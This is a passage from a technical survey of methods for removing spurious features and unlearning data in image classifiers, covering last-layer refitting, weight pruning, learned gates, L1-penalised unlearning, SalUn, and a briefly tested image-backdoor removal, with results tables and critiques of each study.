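Waterbirds, a standard benchmark for this problem, consists of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto backgrounds of water or land. The classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, about 95% of the 4,795 images show a bird on its matching background. The other 240 images fall into two mismatched groups, the smaller of which has 56 images. A classifier that used only the background would be right about 95% of the time on such data, so average accuracy is a poor measure. Researchers instead divide the test images into four groups by bird and background and report the lowest accuracy among them, called the worst-group accuracy.

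CelebA, another common test set, contains photographs of celebrities. The task is to recognise blond hair, and the spurious feature is gender. Blond men make up 1% of the training images.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested whether a biased network fails to learn the right features or learns them but gives them too little weight. They trained the image network ResNet-50 on versions of Waterbirds that differed in the share of birds shown against matching backgrounds, then tested it on ordinary images and on the same birds against plain grey.

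| Training images with a matching background | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary images | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The network recognised birds almost equally well in all three cases, even when it had never seen a mismatched background. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the network's score for an image was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. This suggests that evidence from the bird and the background stays largely separate until the last layer adds it together, so changing that layer could remove most of the background's effect.

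They found a limit in harder tests, where each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 in its top half and a more complex picture in its bottom half. The bottom half determined the label, but in some training sets the digit also predicted it perfectly. Networks trained on those sets had a worst-group accuracy of 0%. A new last layer still predicted the label well when the bottom half was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not when it was a photograph of a car or truck. If a spurious feature is perfectly predictive and much easier to learn than the intended feature, the network may never learn the intended one properly.

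### Refitting the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues call their method deep feature reweighting. It has five steps:

1. Train the whole network on the biased data in the ordinary way.
2. Discard the last layer and run held-out images through the rest of the network. For ResNet-50, this gives 2,048 numbers per image, one from each neuron that fed the last layer.
3. Keep all the held-out images from the smallest group and draw the same number from every other group. On Waterbirds this gives four groups of 133, or 532 images.
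4. Fit a new last layer to these images by logistic regression with an L1 penalty.
5. Repeat the last two steps for ten random draws and average the resulting weights.

If z is the list of neuron outputs for an image and its label y is +1 or −1, the fourth step minimises

average of ln(1 + e^(−y(w·z + b))) + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|

This objective is convex, although the full network's loss is not. With the earlier weights frozen, z is fixed, so the score w·z + b is linear in the remaining weights. The logarithmic loss is convex in the score, since its second derivative is q(1 − q), where q is the predicted probability of one class. The loss is therefore also convex in the weights, and adding the L1 penalty keeps it convex, so every local minimum is a global minimum.

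The optimality conditions have the same form as the lasso's, except that the residual is the label (0 or 1) minus the predicted probability. In balanced data, a neuron that responds only to the background is uncorrelated with the label, so the penalty can set its weight to zero. Correlations between neurons can still cause false selections, as in linear regression. The averaging also reduces the number of zeros, because an averaged weight is zero only if all ten fits set it to zero, unless values happen to cancel.

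| Test set | Worst-group accuracy before | After | Average accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |

The averages fall because they weight each group by its share of the training data, where the spurious feature is useful. The worst-group results are close to those of Group DRO, which trains the whole network to do well on its worst group. Group DRO reached 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA, but it needs a group label for every training image, while deep feature reweighting needs labels only for the held-out images.

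Image networks often classify by texture where people would use shape, and refitting was less successful at changing this broader tendency. When Kirichenko and colleagues refitted the last layer of an ImageNet classifier on images without their original textures, the share of images with conflicting shape and texture that it classified by shape rose from 21.4% to 34.0%. Training the whole network on such images raised it to 81.4%. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 76.0% to 65.1% with refitting and to 60.3% with full training.

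### The penalty or the balanced data

Kirichenko and colleagues also refitted the last layer without the L1 penalty, which helps to separate its effect from that of the balanced data.

| Last layer | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.9% | 46.9% |
| Refitted on balanced data, no L1 penalty | 87.7% | 86.0% |
| Refitted on balanced data, with L1 penalty | 92.9% | 88.3% |

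Balanced data alone give about 13 of the 18 points gained on Waterbirds and 39 of the 41 gained on CelebA, and the penalty adds the rest. Kirichenko and colleagues attribute the penalty's benefit to having many more neurons than images. With 2,048 weights and 532 images, an unpenalised regression can usually fit the images perfectly, including by using chance patterns in irrelevant neurons.

However, this does not establish that the zeros themselves help. *Freeze then Train* (Ye, Zou and Zhang, 2023) used the same refitting procedure but dropped the L1 penalty because it barely improved accuracy and made retraining much slower. Ye and colleagues still tuned the regularisation strength, and their software applies an L2 penalty by default. The two results are compatible if refitting on a few hundred images requires limiting the size of the weights, but not necessarily setting any to zero. Comparing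 the accuracies directly would be misleading, because Ye and colleagues report the lowest accuracy among two groups, defined by the spurious feature alone, instead of four.

Retraining the last layer also works better when the balanced images are new to the network. When Kirichenko and colleagues drew them from the training set, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 80.7%. It rose to 89.0% when they repeated this with a network trained without any blond men, so that those in the balanced set were new to it. This is probably because the first network had partly memorised its few training images of blond men, which would make their features easier to classify than those of new images. A last layer fitted to those features would then generalise poorly.

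The balanced data are enough to choose among existing features but not to learn good new ones. Retraining the last block of layers from scratch on the balanced set gave 90.7% on Waterbirds and 83.0% on CelebA, and retraining the whole network gave 35.6% and 77.8%.

### What remains after refitting

In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied the same method to Waterbirds and to ISIC Skin, a medical dataset where the task is to tell malignant skin lesions from benign ones. Nearly half of the benign images show a coloured patch on the patient's skin, and none of the malignant ones do. To test whether a classifier used the patches, the researchers pasted some onto malignant images in the validation and test sets.

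| Group | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 99.6% | 95.6% |
| Landbird on water | 86.5% | 91.3% |
| Waterbird on water | 96.5% | 95.1% |
| Waterbird on land | 72.9% | 92.6% |
| Benign, with patch | 100.0% | 95.8% |
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Malignant, with patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |

On Waterbirds, the gap between matching and mismatched backgrounds shrank from 13 to 4 points for landbirds and from 24 to 3 for waterbirds, so the background still seems to have some effect.

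The medical results are less clear. Le and colleagues report that refitting raised accuracy from 64.4% to 85.8% in the group that had been worst, but the worst group afterwards was benign lesions without a patch, at 77.7%. If the original network had treated every patch as a sign of a benign lesion, pasted patches should have reduced its accuracy on malignant images, yet it scored about 65% on them with or without patches. After refitting, it did much better on malignant images with a patch than on those without. The patches on malignant images were all pasted and those on benign images were real, so refitting on this supposedly balanced data may have introduced a new spurious feature, with the new last layer recognising pasted patches and treating them as a sign of cancer.

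On average over five runs, 96% of the refitted last-layer weights were zero on ISIC Skin and 65% on Waterbirds, leaving about 80 and 720 of the 2,048 neurons in use. Le and colleagues examined individual neurons by mapping which parts of an image activated them. Some neurons with zero weights responded to patches or to the edges of the image. Some with large weights responded only to the lesion, but others responded to the patch when there was one and to the lesion when there wasn't.

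The last layer can't separate the lesion from the patch in a mixed neuron like this, because setting the neuron's weight to zero loses information about the lesion and keeping it lets the patch affect the diagnosis. Each zero removes a whole neuron from the decision, so the number of zeros doesn't measure how much the remaining neurons depend on the patch. The evidence for mixed neurons consists of selected examples, and Le and colleagues acknowledge that activation maps may be inaccurate, but the maps show how a heavily pruned layer could still use a spurious feature.

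### When training mixes the features

Ye and colleagues studied when refitting should fail, using a two-layer linear network. In their model, the label equals a true signal plus noise of variance a. In the training data, the spurious feature equals the label plus noise of variance b. The best predictor on those data then gives

- weight b/(a + b) to the true signal;
- weight a/(a + b) to the spurious feature.

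The less noisy source gets more weight, even if it is spurious. Suppose the network passes only this mixture to its last layer. In the new setting, the spurious feature is pure noise, and refitting can rescale the mixture but cannot separate its parts. If the true signal has variance 1, the avoidable part of the squared error after the best rescaling is as follows, where 1 would mean that the mixture was useless.

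| Label noise a | Spurious noise b | Weight on true signal | Avoidable error after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.8 | 0.02 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.62 |

Real networks pass on many features, but Ye and colleagues prove similar limits for linear networks that pass on more than one feature. When a is smaller than b, the error after long training and refitting is at most about 1 + a/b times the lowest possible error, but when a is much larger than b, it can be many times the lowest.

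They tested this by giving some Waterbirds images the wrong label and measuring accuracy on correctly labelled test images. With no wrong labels, training the network on Waterbirds before refitting improved worst-group accuracy by 1.8 points over using features learned from ImageNet alone. With 10% wrong labels, the same training reduced accuracy by 5.5 points. Waterbirds normally has almost no label noise and about 5% noise in the background, conditions that favour refitting.

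Their method, Freeze then Train, keeps some features from being trained on the labels. It computes the main directions in which the pretrained network's features vary, freezes a quarter of the final features to those directions, and trains the rest normally. With 10% wrong labels, this raised worst-group accuracy after refitting from 87.6% to 92.4%. Compressing all the features to 64 combinations before refitting made almost no difference. So a small number of directions was enough, and the researchers found them without an L1 penalty.

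### Features from every layer

A network may also discard useful features before the last layer. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, therefore gave the classifier access to features from all layers. They fitted a linear classifier with a group penalty, which treats the weights leaving each feature as one group. They then ranked the features by the length of each feature's weight vector, kept a percentage set separately from the penalty, and trained a new classifier on the features they kept.

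| Test set | Last layer only, worst group | All layers, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 86.0% | 88.6% |
| Waterbirds | 92.8% | 90.9% |
| HAM10000 (skin lesions) | 67.3% | 69.7% |

The gain on HAM10000 is about the size of the variation between runs. The gain on CelebA is clearer, but Kirichenko and colleagues had already reached 88.3% with the last layer alone, so part of the difference may come from a weaker baseline. Most of the selected features came from late layers. When Hameed and colleagues selected features on unbalanced data instead, more of the features came from early layers, which they attribute to strong spurious features there.

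### Learned gates

Removing single weights deeper in the network could separate features that share a neuron in the last layer. Researchers use gradient descent to learn which weights to keep. They freeze the weights and give each weight wᵢ a gate, a number θᵢ that determines the probability of keeping it:

probability of keeping wᵢ = 1/(1 + e^(−θᵢ))

At each step, the algorithm draws a random mask of zeros and ones from these probabilities and multiplies the weights by it. Each mask entry jumps between zero and one, so its slope isn't useful for training. The algorithm therefore adds random noise to θᵢ and passes the sum through a smooth curve from zero to one. It rounds the result to run the network and uses the slope of the curve to update θᵢ. At the end, it keeps the weights whose probability is above one half.

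*Out of Spuriousity* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2024) describes a standard sparsity term for this procedure, a constant times Σθᵢ. The term lowers every gate at the same rate, except where doing so would increase the loss. If a weight has no effect on the training loss, its gate falls until the weight is removed, much as soft-thresholding removes a weight that the data don't support.

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues used gates of this kind to show that biased networks contain subnetworks that depend less on spurious features. Park, Lee and colleagues (2022) point out in *Training Debiased Subnetworks with Contrastive Weight Pruning* that this required enough examples that break the spurious pattern, and they use a simple linear model to explain why. In the model, one feature always matches the label, and each of many spurious features matches it with probability p. Keeping a spurious weight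 raises the average score for the correct label in proportion to 2p − 1, which is zero only at p = 0.5. At p = 0.95 this factor is 0.9, so training the gates on the biased data favors keeping the spurious weights.

The developer can reach that point by adding examples in which the spurious features contradict the label. If these make up a share φ of the data, the spurious features match the label with probability p(1 − φ), which is one half when

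φ = 1 − 1/(2p)

For p = 0.95, φ is about 47%. This is the same requirement as in the cow example, where grass becomes irrelevant once it no longer predicts cows.

### Contrastive pruning

Park and colleagues wanted to balance the data without labelling the spurious feature. They first trained a deliberately biased network, using a loss that gave more weight to examples the network already classified easily. They treated the images this network misclassified as exceptions to the spurious pattern. They then trained gates on a second, ordinary network, showing it those images more often.

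The method also uses a contrastive loss, which compares the network's features for pairs of images and rewards similarity between images of the same class. The method chooses the pairs to bring pattern-breaking images closer to the rest of their class. A gate that lets through background information makes the features of two cows on different backgrounds less similar, so closing it reduces this loss. After pruning, the method fine-tunes the remaining weights with the same losses.

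The penalty in this method, a constant times Σ|θᵢ|, has a different effect from the one Le and colleagues describe. It pulls each gate towards zero, where the probability of keeping the weight is one half. A gate that the data don't affect therefore ends up near the cut-off instead of clearly marked for removal.

The table compares the method with ordinary training and with Zhang and colleagues' approach when only 0.5% of the training images break the spurious pattern. In Colored MNIST, the colour of a handwritten digit predicts which digit it is. In Corrupted CIFAR-10, the type of image damage, such as blur, predicts the object.

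| Method | Colored MNIST | Corrupted CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.4% | 22.0% |
| Gates trained on the biased data | 61.0% | 23.9% |
| Best other method compared | 86.7% | 27.9% |
| Contrastive pruning | 93.4% | 35.9% |

Gates trained on the biased data made almost no difference, as the linear model predicts. Another experiment shows how much pruning adds once the data are better balanced. It uses Colored MNIST with 1% pattern-breaking images and a weaker optimiser, which lowers all the figures:

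| Training | No pruning | With pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern-breaking images shown more often | 73.2% | 84.8% |
| The same, with the contrastive loss | 79.3% | 88.0% |

Ordinary training reached 43.1%. Showing the pattern-breaking images more often added 30 points without any pruning, and pruning added another 12. On CelebA, pruning also raised worst-group accuracy, from 67.9% to 79.3%. Pruning contributed more than the L1 penalty did in the last-layer experiments, but the change in the data again had the greater effect.

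The method depends on finding images that break the spurious pattern. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 1% such images, 86% of the images it selected broke the pattern. When Park and colleagues used a simpler selection method, only 20% did, and final accuracy fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, still above the best competing method's 34.6%.

Le and colleagues proposed PRUSC, which doesn't need misclassified images, so it is useful when a trained network classifies nearly all its training data correctly. They observed that images with the same spurious feature tend to cluster in the network's last hidden layer. PRUSC finds these clusters and trains gates with a contrastive loss that pushes apart images from the same cluster and brings together images of the same class. Le and colleagues report better worst-group accuracy than every other method without group labels on Waterbirds, CelebA and ISIC Skin. PRUSC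 assumes that the clusters correspond to unwanted features, but a cluster could also reflect a useful distinction within a class.

### Subnetworks in frozen networks

Park and colleagues fine-tuned the network after pruning, so their results do not show whether the pruned network was already unbiased. In *Debiasing surgeon*, Nahon, De Moura Matos and colleagues (2024) kept every surviving weight at its original value. They attached a small extra classifier to the network's features and trained it to predict the spurious feature. At the same time, they trained gates to keep the main task's loss low and make the extra classifier's predictions uninformative. This method requires labels for the spurious feature and a set of unbiased images.

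The method was tested on handwritten digits whose background colour predicts the digit in most of the training data. Random guessing would give 10% accuracy in every column.

| Digits with the matching colour | Digit accuracy before | After | Colour accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 88.5% | 97.8% | 15.7% |
| 99.5% | 74.2% | 97.3% | 17.1% |
| 99.7% | 46.0% | 89.4% | 27.8% |
| 99.9% | 10.0% | 22.3% | 23.1% |

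At 99%, the extra classifier identified the colour 98.5% of the time before pruning. The gates removed 46.5% of the weights and reduced this to 15.7%, while digit recognition improved. The original network therefore contained a good digit classifier that needed no further training. At 99.9%, the method failed, probably because the original network had seen too few counterexamples to learn the shapes of the digits. Pruning also recovered almost nothing when the original training stopped after one pass through the data, because the network learned colour in a small fraction of that pass and shape only much later.

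The researchers got these figures by training the gates on 36,000 unbiased images, far more than a developer would normally have for a spurious feature. The extra classifier was no larger than the network's last layer, so it measured only how much colour information a classifier of that size could extract.

A harder version of the task used two background colours, both of which predicted the digit. Pruning the network to remove its reliance on colour reduced its average accuracy from 58.9% to 36.4%. The original network was right 100% of the time when both colours matched the digit and 7.7% of the time when neither did. After pruning, accuracy was between 35% and 40% in every case, so the network was about equally accurate whatever the colours, but it misclassified most digits.

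The published results do not give a reliable ranking of these methods. Kirichenko and colleagues report accuracy on the worst-performing of four groups, while Nahon and colleagues report average accuracy on balanced test sets. The methods also use different amounts of unbiased data and different labels.

### Errors on rare groups

Most pruning aims to make a network smaller, and the score used to choose what to remove does not take spurious features into account. Hooker and colleagues reported in 2020 that image classifiers pruned this way can keep almost the same overall accuracy while making disproportionately more errors on rare groups. Nahon and colleagues describe the evidence on pruning and bias as unsettled.

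Average accuracy can hide such losses. Images of blond men make up 1% of the CelebA training set. If a classifier's accuracy on them fell from 50% to zero, its average accuracy on data with the same proportions would fall by only half a percentage point.

A sparsity penalty can cause the same problem. Suppose only images of blond men push a particular weight away from zero, with an average gradient of size 0.5 when the weight is zero. If those images make up 1% of the training set, the average gradient over the whole set is only 0.005, so an L1 penalty of 0.01 keeps the weight at zero. If the four groups were equally represented, the average gradient would be 0.125, and the weight would grow despite the same penalty. A wanted skill that appears in only 1% of a retain set can be lost in the same way, so developers need to measure accuracy separately on rare but important cases and may have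 to give them more weight in the retained data.

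## L1-penalised unlearning in image models

The most direct test of the argument from missing support is to fine-tune a trained network on the retain set with an L1 penalty, then measure what it can still do with the forget set. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023) did this with image classifiers in *Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning*. The penalty made a large difference when the network had to forget a whole class of images, and less difference when it had to forget a random sample. The researchers did not set the shrunken weights to exactly zero in either case.

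### The objective and the two tests

Starting from the trained weights, Jia and colleagues minimise

L_retain(w) + λ Σ |wᵢ|

where L_retain is the ordinary loss on the retain set. The forget set does not appear in the objective. Most of their experiments use ResNet-18 and the CIFAR-10 photographs, with a penalty λ of about 0.0005.

The forget set is every training image of one class in one test and a random 10% of the training images from all classes in the other. Each unlearned network is compared with one retrained from scratch on the retain set. Retraining takes about 43 minutes, while fine-tuning takes about two and a half minutes, with or without the penalty.

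Unlearning aims to match the retrained network, so a higher error on the forget set is not always better. A network retrained without a class gets all of that class's images wrong, but one retrained without a random tenth of the images still classifies about 95% of that tenth correctly, because it has learned from similar images.

### Forgetting a class

Retraining gives 100% error on the forgotten class in every row below. The test accuracies exclude that class. SVHN is a dataset of house-number photographs, and Swin is an image transformer.

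| Data and network | Forget-class error, fine-tuning | Forget-class error, with L1 | Test accuracy, retraining | Test accuracy, fine-tuning | Test accuracy, with L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 22.5% | 100% | 94.8% | 94.3% | 93.4% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 15.0% | 93.1% | 73.7% | 74.9% | 70.7% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 11.5% | 100% | 95.7% | 96.0% | 95.9% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 63.6% | 99.9% | 69.5% | 69.8% | 68.0% |
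| CIFAR-10, Swin | 8.6% | 98.8% | 80.1% | 79.7% | 80.2% |

Plain fine-tuning leaves most of the class intact in four of the five cases, as we would expect if training on the retain set barely changes the weights that recognise it. Adding the L1 penalty removes almost all of the class, and test accuracy is at most about three points lower than with retraining.

The last layer suggests why. For a retained image, the loss gradient for the weight from neuron j to the forgotten class's output is p·zⱼ, where p is the probability the network gives the forgotten class and zⱼ is the neuron's output. Since zⱼ is never negative in ResNet-18, every retained image pushes these weights down, but only weakly, because a well-trained network already gives the forgotten class a very low probability on other images. If p is 0.0001 and zⱼ is 1, the gradient is 0.0001. The penalty pulls every positive weight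 down at a rate of 0.0005, five times as fast.

A classifier can reach 100% error on a forgotten class just by never outputting that label, even if its earlier layers still distinguish the class from the others. The original implementation of Fisher forgetting, another unlearning method in the comparison, deletes the output for the forgotten class.

One experiment provides some evidence about the earlier layers. Jia and colleagues removed between 100 and 300 classes from an ImageNet classifier, then froze it and fitted a new last layer for other image tasks. Its accuracy was within 0.25 points of that of networks retrained without those classes. This is weak evidence that the features matched, since the original classifier was also within 0.9 points of the retrained networks.

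### Forgetting random images

Jia and colleagues compared three penalty schedules on the random forget set. The constant schedule keeps the penalty weight at λ, the growing schedule raises it linearly from near zero to 2λ, and the decaying schedule lowers it from near 2λ. All figures except those in the last column are error rates.

| Method | Forgotten images | Retained images | Test images | Forgotten images judged unseen |
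|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 5.4% | 0.0% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Fine-tuning, no penalty | 6.8% | 3.4% | 9.9% | 15.0% |
| Constant penalty | 6.6% | 3.5% | 12.7% | 14.6% |
| Growing penalty | 3.8% | 2.9% | 9.4% | 8.8% |
| Decaying penalty | 5.4% | 2.6% | 8.7% | 12.7% |

Test accuracy is 7.12 points lower than with retraining under the constant penalty and 3.16 points lower under the decaying one. Plain fine-tuning, which has no penalty, is 4.29 points lower, so the decaying penalty loses less accuracy than no penalty. Jia and colleagues conclude that it is best to promote sparsity early and then let the network recover its accuracy. This fits the argument from missing support. Once the penalty weakens, training can restore the weights that matter for the retain set, but there is no gradient to restore weights that the retain set does not use.

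Fine-tuning with the decaying penalty gives almost the same error on the forgotten images as retraining does, but this is weak evidence of forgetting because the network also became worse at classifying other images. A network that had never seen the forgotten images should misclassify them about as often as test images. The retrained network does, with errors of 5.4% on the forgotten images and 5.6% on test images. After fine-tuning with the decaying penalty, the errors are 5.4% and 8.7%, so the network is still 3.4 points better on the images it was supposed to forget. Without a penalty, the difference is 3.0 points. By this measure, fine-tuning with the penalty removed no more memory of the images than fine-tuning alone.

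The result is better on CIFAR-100. After plain fine-tuning, the error is 0.8% on forgotten images and 24.9% on test images, a difference of 24 points. With the penalty, the errors are 20.8% and 28.5%, a difference of about 8 points. On SVHN, the penalty reduces the difference from about 3 points to 1.

The last column in the table comes from a membership inference attack, which predicts whether an image was in the training data. Jia and colleagues trained a simple predictor to separate retained images from test images by the network's confidence, then applied it to the forgotten images. The attack is weak, because it classified 87% of the forgotten images as training images even for the retrained network, which had not been trained on them. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Right to be Forgotten in Pruning*, found such attacks unreliable for another reason. By slightly changing the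 ratio of training to test images used to fit the predictor, they could get almost any result between 0 and 1.

### Step size and the missing zeros

*SalUn* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) repeated the random test with the same network and data, and got a very different result for plain fine-tuning. The error on forgotten images was 0.6%, compared with 6.8% in the earlier experiment, and test accuracy was 94.1% instead of 90.1%. The most likely reason is a difference in step size, which both groups chose by searching a wide range. Larger steps change the weights more, which makes the network forget some of its training images and lowers its accuracy. With the L1 penalty, the error on forgotten images was 4.2% and test accuracy was 91.6%. The penalty clearly helped in this experiment, but its measured benefit depends on how well the method it is compared with has been tuned.

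The results also varied widely between runs. When Fan and colleagues increased the forget set to half the training data, the L1 method averaged 1.4% error on the forgotten images, compared with 7.9% for retraining, and its standard deviation over ten runs was 6.3 points.

The penalty probably did not bring most unused weights to zero. Ten passes through 45,000 retained images in batches of 256 take about 1,760 steps. With λ = 0.0005 and a step size of 0.01, the penalty moves a weight by 0.000005 per step, or about 0.009 over the whole run. Standard momentum would increase this to about 0.09. The weights in ResNet-18's widest layers typically start training with a standard deviation of about 0.02, so the penalty can shrink them substantially. Whether it removes them depends on the optimiser's settings.

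Jia and colleagues did not apply a threshold to the weights afterwards, and they plot the penalised network at 0% sparsity. *PruneForget* also notes that Jia and colleagues' method removes no parameters. The experiments therefore show that shrinking weights towards zero can make a network forget a class, but they do not test whether setting weights to exactly zero would remove the class more completely or more permanently.

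Shrinkage may also work differently here than in a linear model. ResNet-18 has normalisation layers, so shrinking a neuron's incoming weights may do little more than make later gradient steps larger relative to those weights. Part of the penalty's effect could therefore be the same as using a larger step size. Comparing penalised unlearning with plain fine-tuning at several step sizes would help separate the two effects.

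### Pruning first, then unlearning

Jia and colleagues also tried pruning before unlearning. They removed the network's smallest weights in one pass, then applied an existing unlearning method to the sparse network. The table gives their results for forgetting one CIFAR-10 class. Gradient ascent raises the loss on the forget set. Fisher forgetting adds random noise to each weight, scaled according to how sensitive the loss on the retained data is to that weight. Influence unlearning estimates how much the weights would change without the forget set, much as Suriyakumar and Wilson do in a convex model.

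| Method | Forget-class error, dense | Forget-class error, 95% sparse | Test accuracy, dense | Test accuracy, 95% sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 100% | 100% | 94.8% | 91.8% |
| Fine-tuning | 22.5% | 73.6% | 94.3% | 94.3% |
| Gradient ascent | 93.1% | 98.1% | 86.6% | 82.6% |
| Fisher forgetting | 79.9% | 94.8% | 94.2% | 94.0% |
| Influence unlearning | 87.8% | 99.5% | 91.4% | 90.8% |

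Every method forgot more of the class in the sparse network. Fine-tuning improved most, although it varied by more than nine points between runs and remained far from the retrained network. The gain depends on the architecture. In VGG-16, an older image network, pruning 95% of the weights raised the error after fine-tuning only from 28.0% to 34.9%. On CIFAR-100 it rose from 15.0% to 46.4%, and on ImageNet, at 83% sparsity, from 63.6% to 74.7%. With ResNet-18, on all four datasets, fine-tuning the dense network with an L1 penalty removed more of the class than pruning and then fine-tuning. Researchers have also found that some sparse language models unlearn less well.

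The pruning method also matters. Iterative magnitude pruning, which alternates between training the network and removing its smallest weights, gave the most accurate sparse networks, but they forgot no better than the dense one, and forgot less as they became sparser. Jia and colleagues attribute this to the method's repeated use of the training data. The surviving weights are those that helped to fit all of that data, including the forget set. SynFlow, which chooses which weights to prune before training and without data, improved forgetting, but its results were generally further from those of retraining than the results of one-pass pruning were.

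### The error bound

Jia and colleagues support the idea of pruning first with a theorem about gradient ascent. Suppose that training starts from weights w₀ and takes t gradient steps, one example at a time. To a first approximation, the final weights are

w_t ≈ w₀ − η Σ ∇ℓ(w₀, zᵢ)

where ℓ(w₀, zᵢ) is the loss on example zᵢ at the starting weights. In this approximation each example contributes a separate term, so a developer can remove an example's influence by adding its term back. This is one step of gradient ascent.

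The approximation ignores an indirect effect. Each step also changes the weights at which training computes all later gradients, by an amount that depends on the curvature of the loss. Adding the example's own gradient back does not undo this. Jia and colleagues, extending earlier work on dense networks, bound the resulting distance from the retrained weights by roughly

(η²/2)(t − 1) · ‖m ⊙ (w_t − w₀)‖ · σ(m)

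Here m is a pruning mask with a 1 for each remaining weight and a 0 for each pruned weight, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The middle factor is the distance the remaining weights moved during training, and σ(m) is the largest curvature among those weights. Pruning more weights can only reduce these two factors, so the bound falls as sparsity rises.

Unlike the experiments, the bound covers only one deleted example and one unlearning method, gradient ascent. It does not cover fine-tuning or the L1 penalty. It assumes that retraining would use the same mask. Its derivation also drops higher-order terms in the step size, which are small only if training is short and the steps are tiny. For 182 passes through CIFAR-10 in batches of 256, the number of steps t is about 35,500. With a step size of 0.01 and a curvature of 1, the bound is 1.8 times the distance the weights moved during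 training. The training run used steps ten times larger for its first half.

A smaller upper bound also does not imply that the error is smaller or that less of the example's influence remains. Pruning every weight reduces the bound to zero only because no network is left. Distance between weights is a poor guide to behaviour, since deep networks with very different weights can compute the same function, and a small change in weights can remove a skill. The result gives a reason to try sparsity but does not certify that anything has been removed, whereas Suriyakumar and Wilson prove a statistical guarantee of removal for convex models.

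### A planted backdoor

Jia and colleagues also tested a backdoor, the kind of target that best fits the argument from missing support. They added a small patch to 10% of the training images and changed those images' labels to a single wrong class. The trained network predicted that class whenever the patch appeared and otherwise behaved normally.

With pruning alone, the attack succeeded 100% of the time at every sparsity level plotted. This makes sense because training on the poisoned images strengthened the weights for the patch as much as training on other images strengthened the weights for real objects, so there was no reason for the patch weights to be small.

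Fine-tuning on the clean images reduced the attack's success rate with little loss of ordinary accuracy, and the reduction was larger when 90% of the weights had been pruned. Applying the L1 penalty to the dense network also removed most of the attack's effect. These results agree with the argument, since training on clean data no longer reinforces the trigger, but they do not show that the weights for the trigger reached zero.

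Developers can use the method without knowing what the trigger looks like, but they need a retain set that doesn't contain it. Such a set is hard to obtain if nobody knows which images an attacker has changed. Any poisoned images left in the set would produce a gradient that protects the backdoor from the penalty.

### Penalising the change in the weights

An L1 penalty can also apply to how far each weight moves from its original value. The objective is then

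L(w) + λ Σ |wᵢ − wᵢ⁰|

where wᵢ⁰ is the weight before unlearning. This gives a sparse edit, in which most weights keep exactly their old values. Fan and colleagues use it in a variant of their method, SalUn. The loss L in this case has two parts. One trains the network to give random wrong labels to the forgotten images, and the other preserves the right labels for the retained ones.

Each proximal update has four steps:

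1. Take a gradient step on the loss: w′ᵢ = wᵢ − η ∂L/∂wᵢ.
2. Find the total change from the original weight: dᵢ = w′ᵢ − wᵢ⁰.
3. Soft-threshold the change: dᵢ ← sign(dᵢ) · max(0, |dᵢ| − ηλ).
4. Add the result to the original weight: wᵢ ← wᵢ⁰ + dᵢ.

Suppose a weight is originally 0.1 and the threshold ηλ is 0.005. If the first gradient step moves the weight to 0.098, the change of −0.002 is inside the threshold, so the weight returns to 0.1. If the step moves it to 0.08 instead, thresholding shrinks the change from −0.02 to −0.015, so the new weight is 0.085. The weight isn't zero in either case, and would reach zero only if the change after thresholding were exactly −0.1.

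If a weight starts at 0.1 and the loss does not use it, a penalty on the weight itself gradually shrinks it to zero, while a penalty on the change in the weight keeps it at 0.1. Penalising the change therefore does not help remove capabilities that nobody has listed, because it preserves everything that the forget set does not target. It can limit collateral damage when the developer already knows what to remove.

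Before training, the main version of SalUn computes the gradient of the loss on the forget set. It then freezes the half of the weights with the smallest gradients and trains the other half. The table compares both versions of SalUn with the L1 penalty on the weights, using ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Each figure is the difference from retraining in percentage points, averaged over the error on forgotten images, the accuracy on retained and test images, and the membership attack.

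| Method | Random 10% | Random 50% | One class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 3.78 | 6.79 | 19.29 |
| L1 penalty on the weights | 2.26 | 5.72 | 0.56 |
| SalUn, weights chosen in advance | 1.15 | 2.65 | 0.56 |
| SalUn, L1 penalty on the change | 2.19 | 4.30 | 1.29 |

The L1 penalty on the weights matched SalUn in forgetting a class, although it never used the forget set. It did worse at forgetting random images, where the retained data contain many similar pictures that support the same weights. The gap widened on Tiny ImageNet, which has more classes and larger pictures, with averages of 15.46 for the L1 penalty and 6.10 for SalUn. These averages depend heavily on the membership attack, which accounts for almost two thirds of the L1 penalty's difference on the 50% test.

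Fan and colleagues suggest that the soft-thresholded version performed worse because it may not produce a strictly sparse edit. A penalty strength that decayed during training worked best, as it did for the penalty on the weights.

### Image generators

A diffusion model generates an image by starting with random noise and removing a little of it at a time, guided by a class name or a text prompt. Fan and colleagues tried to remove a small diffusion model's ability to generate aeroplanes. In their examples, models fine-tuned with or without an L1 penalty still generated aeroplanes on request, while a model retrained without aeroplane images generated unrelated images.

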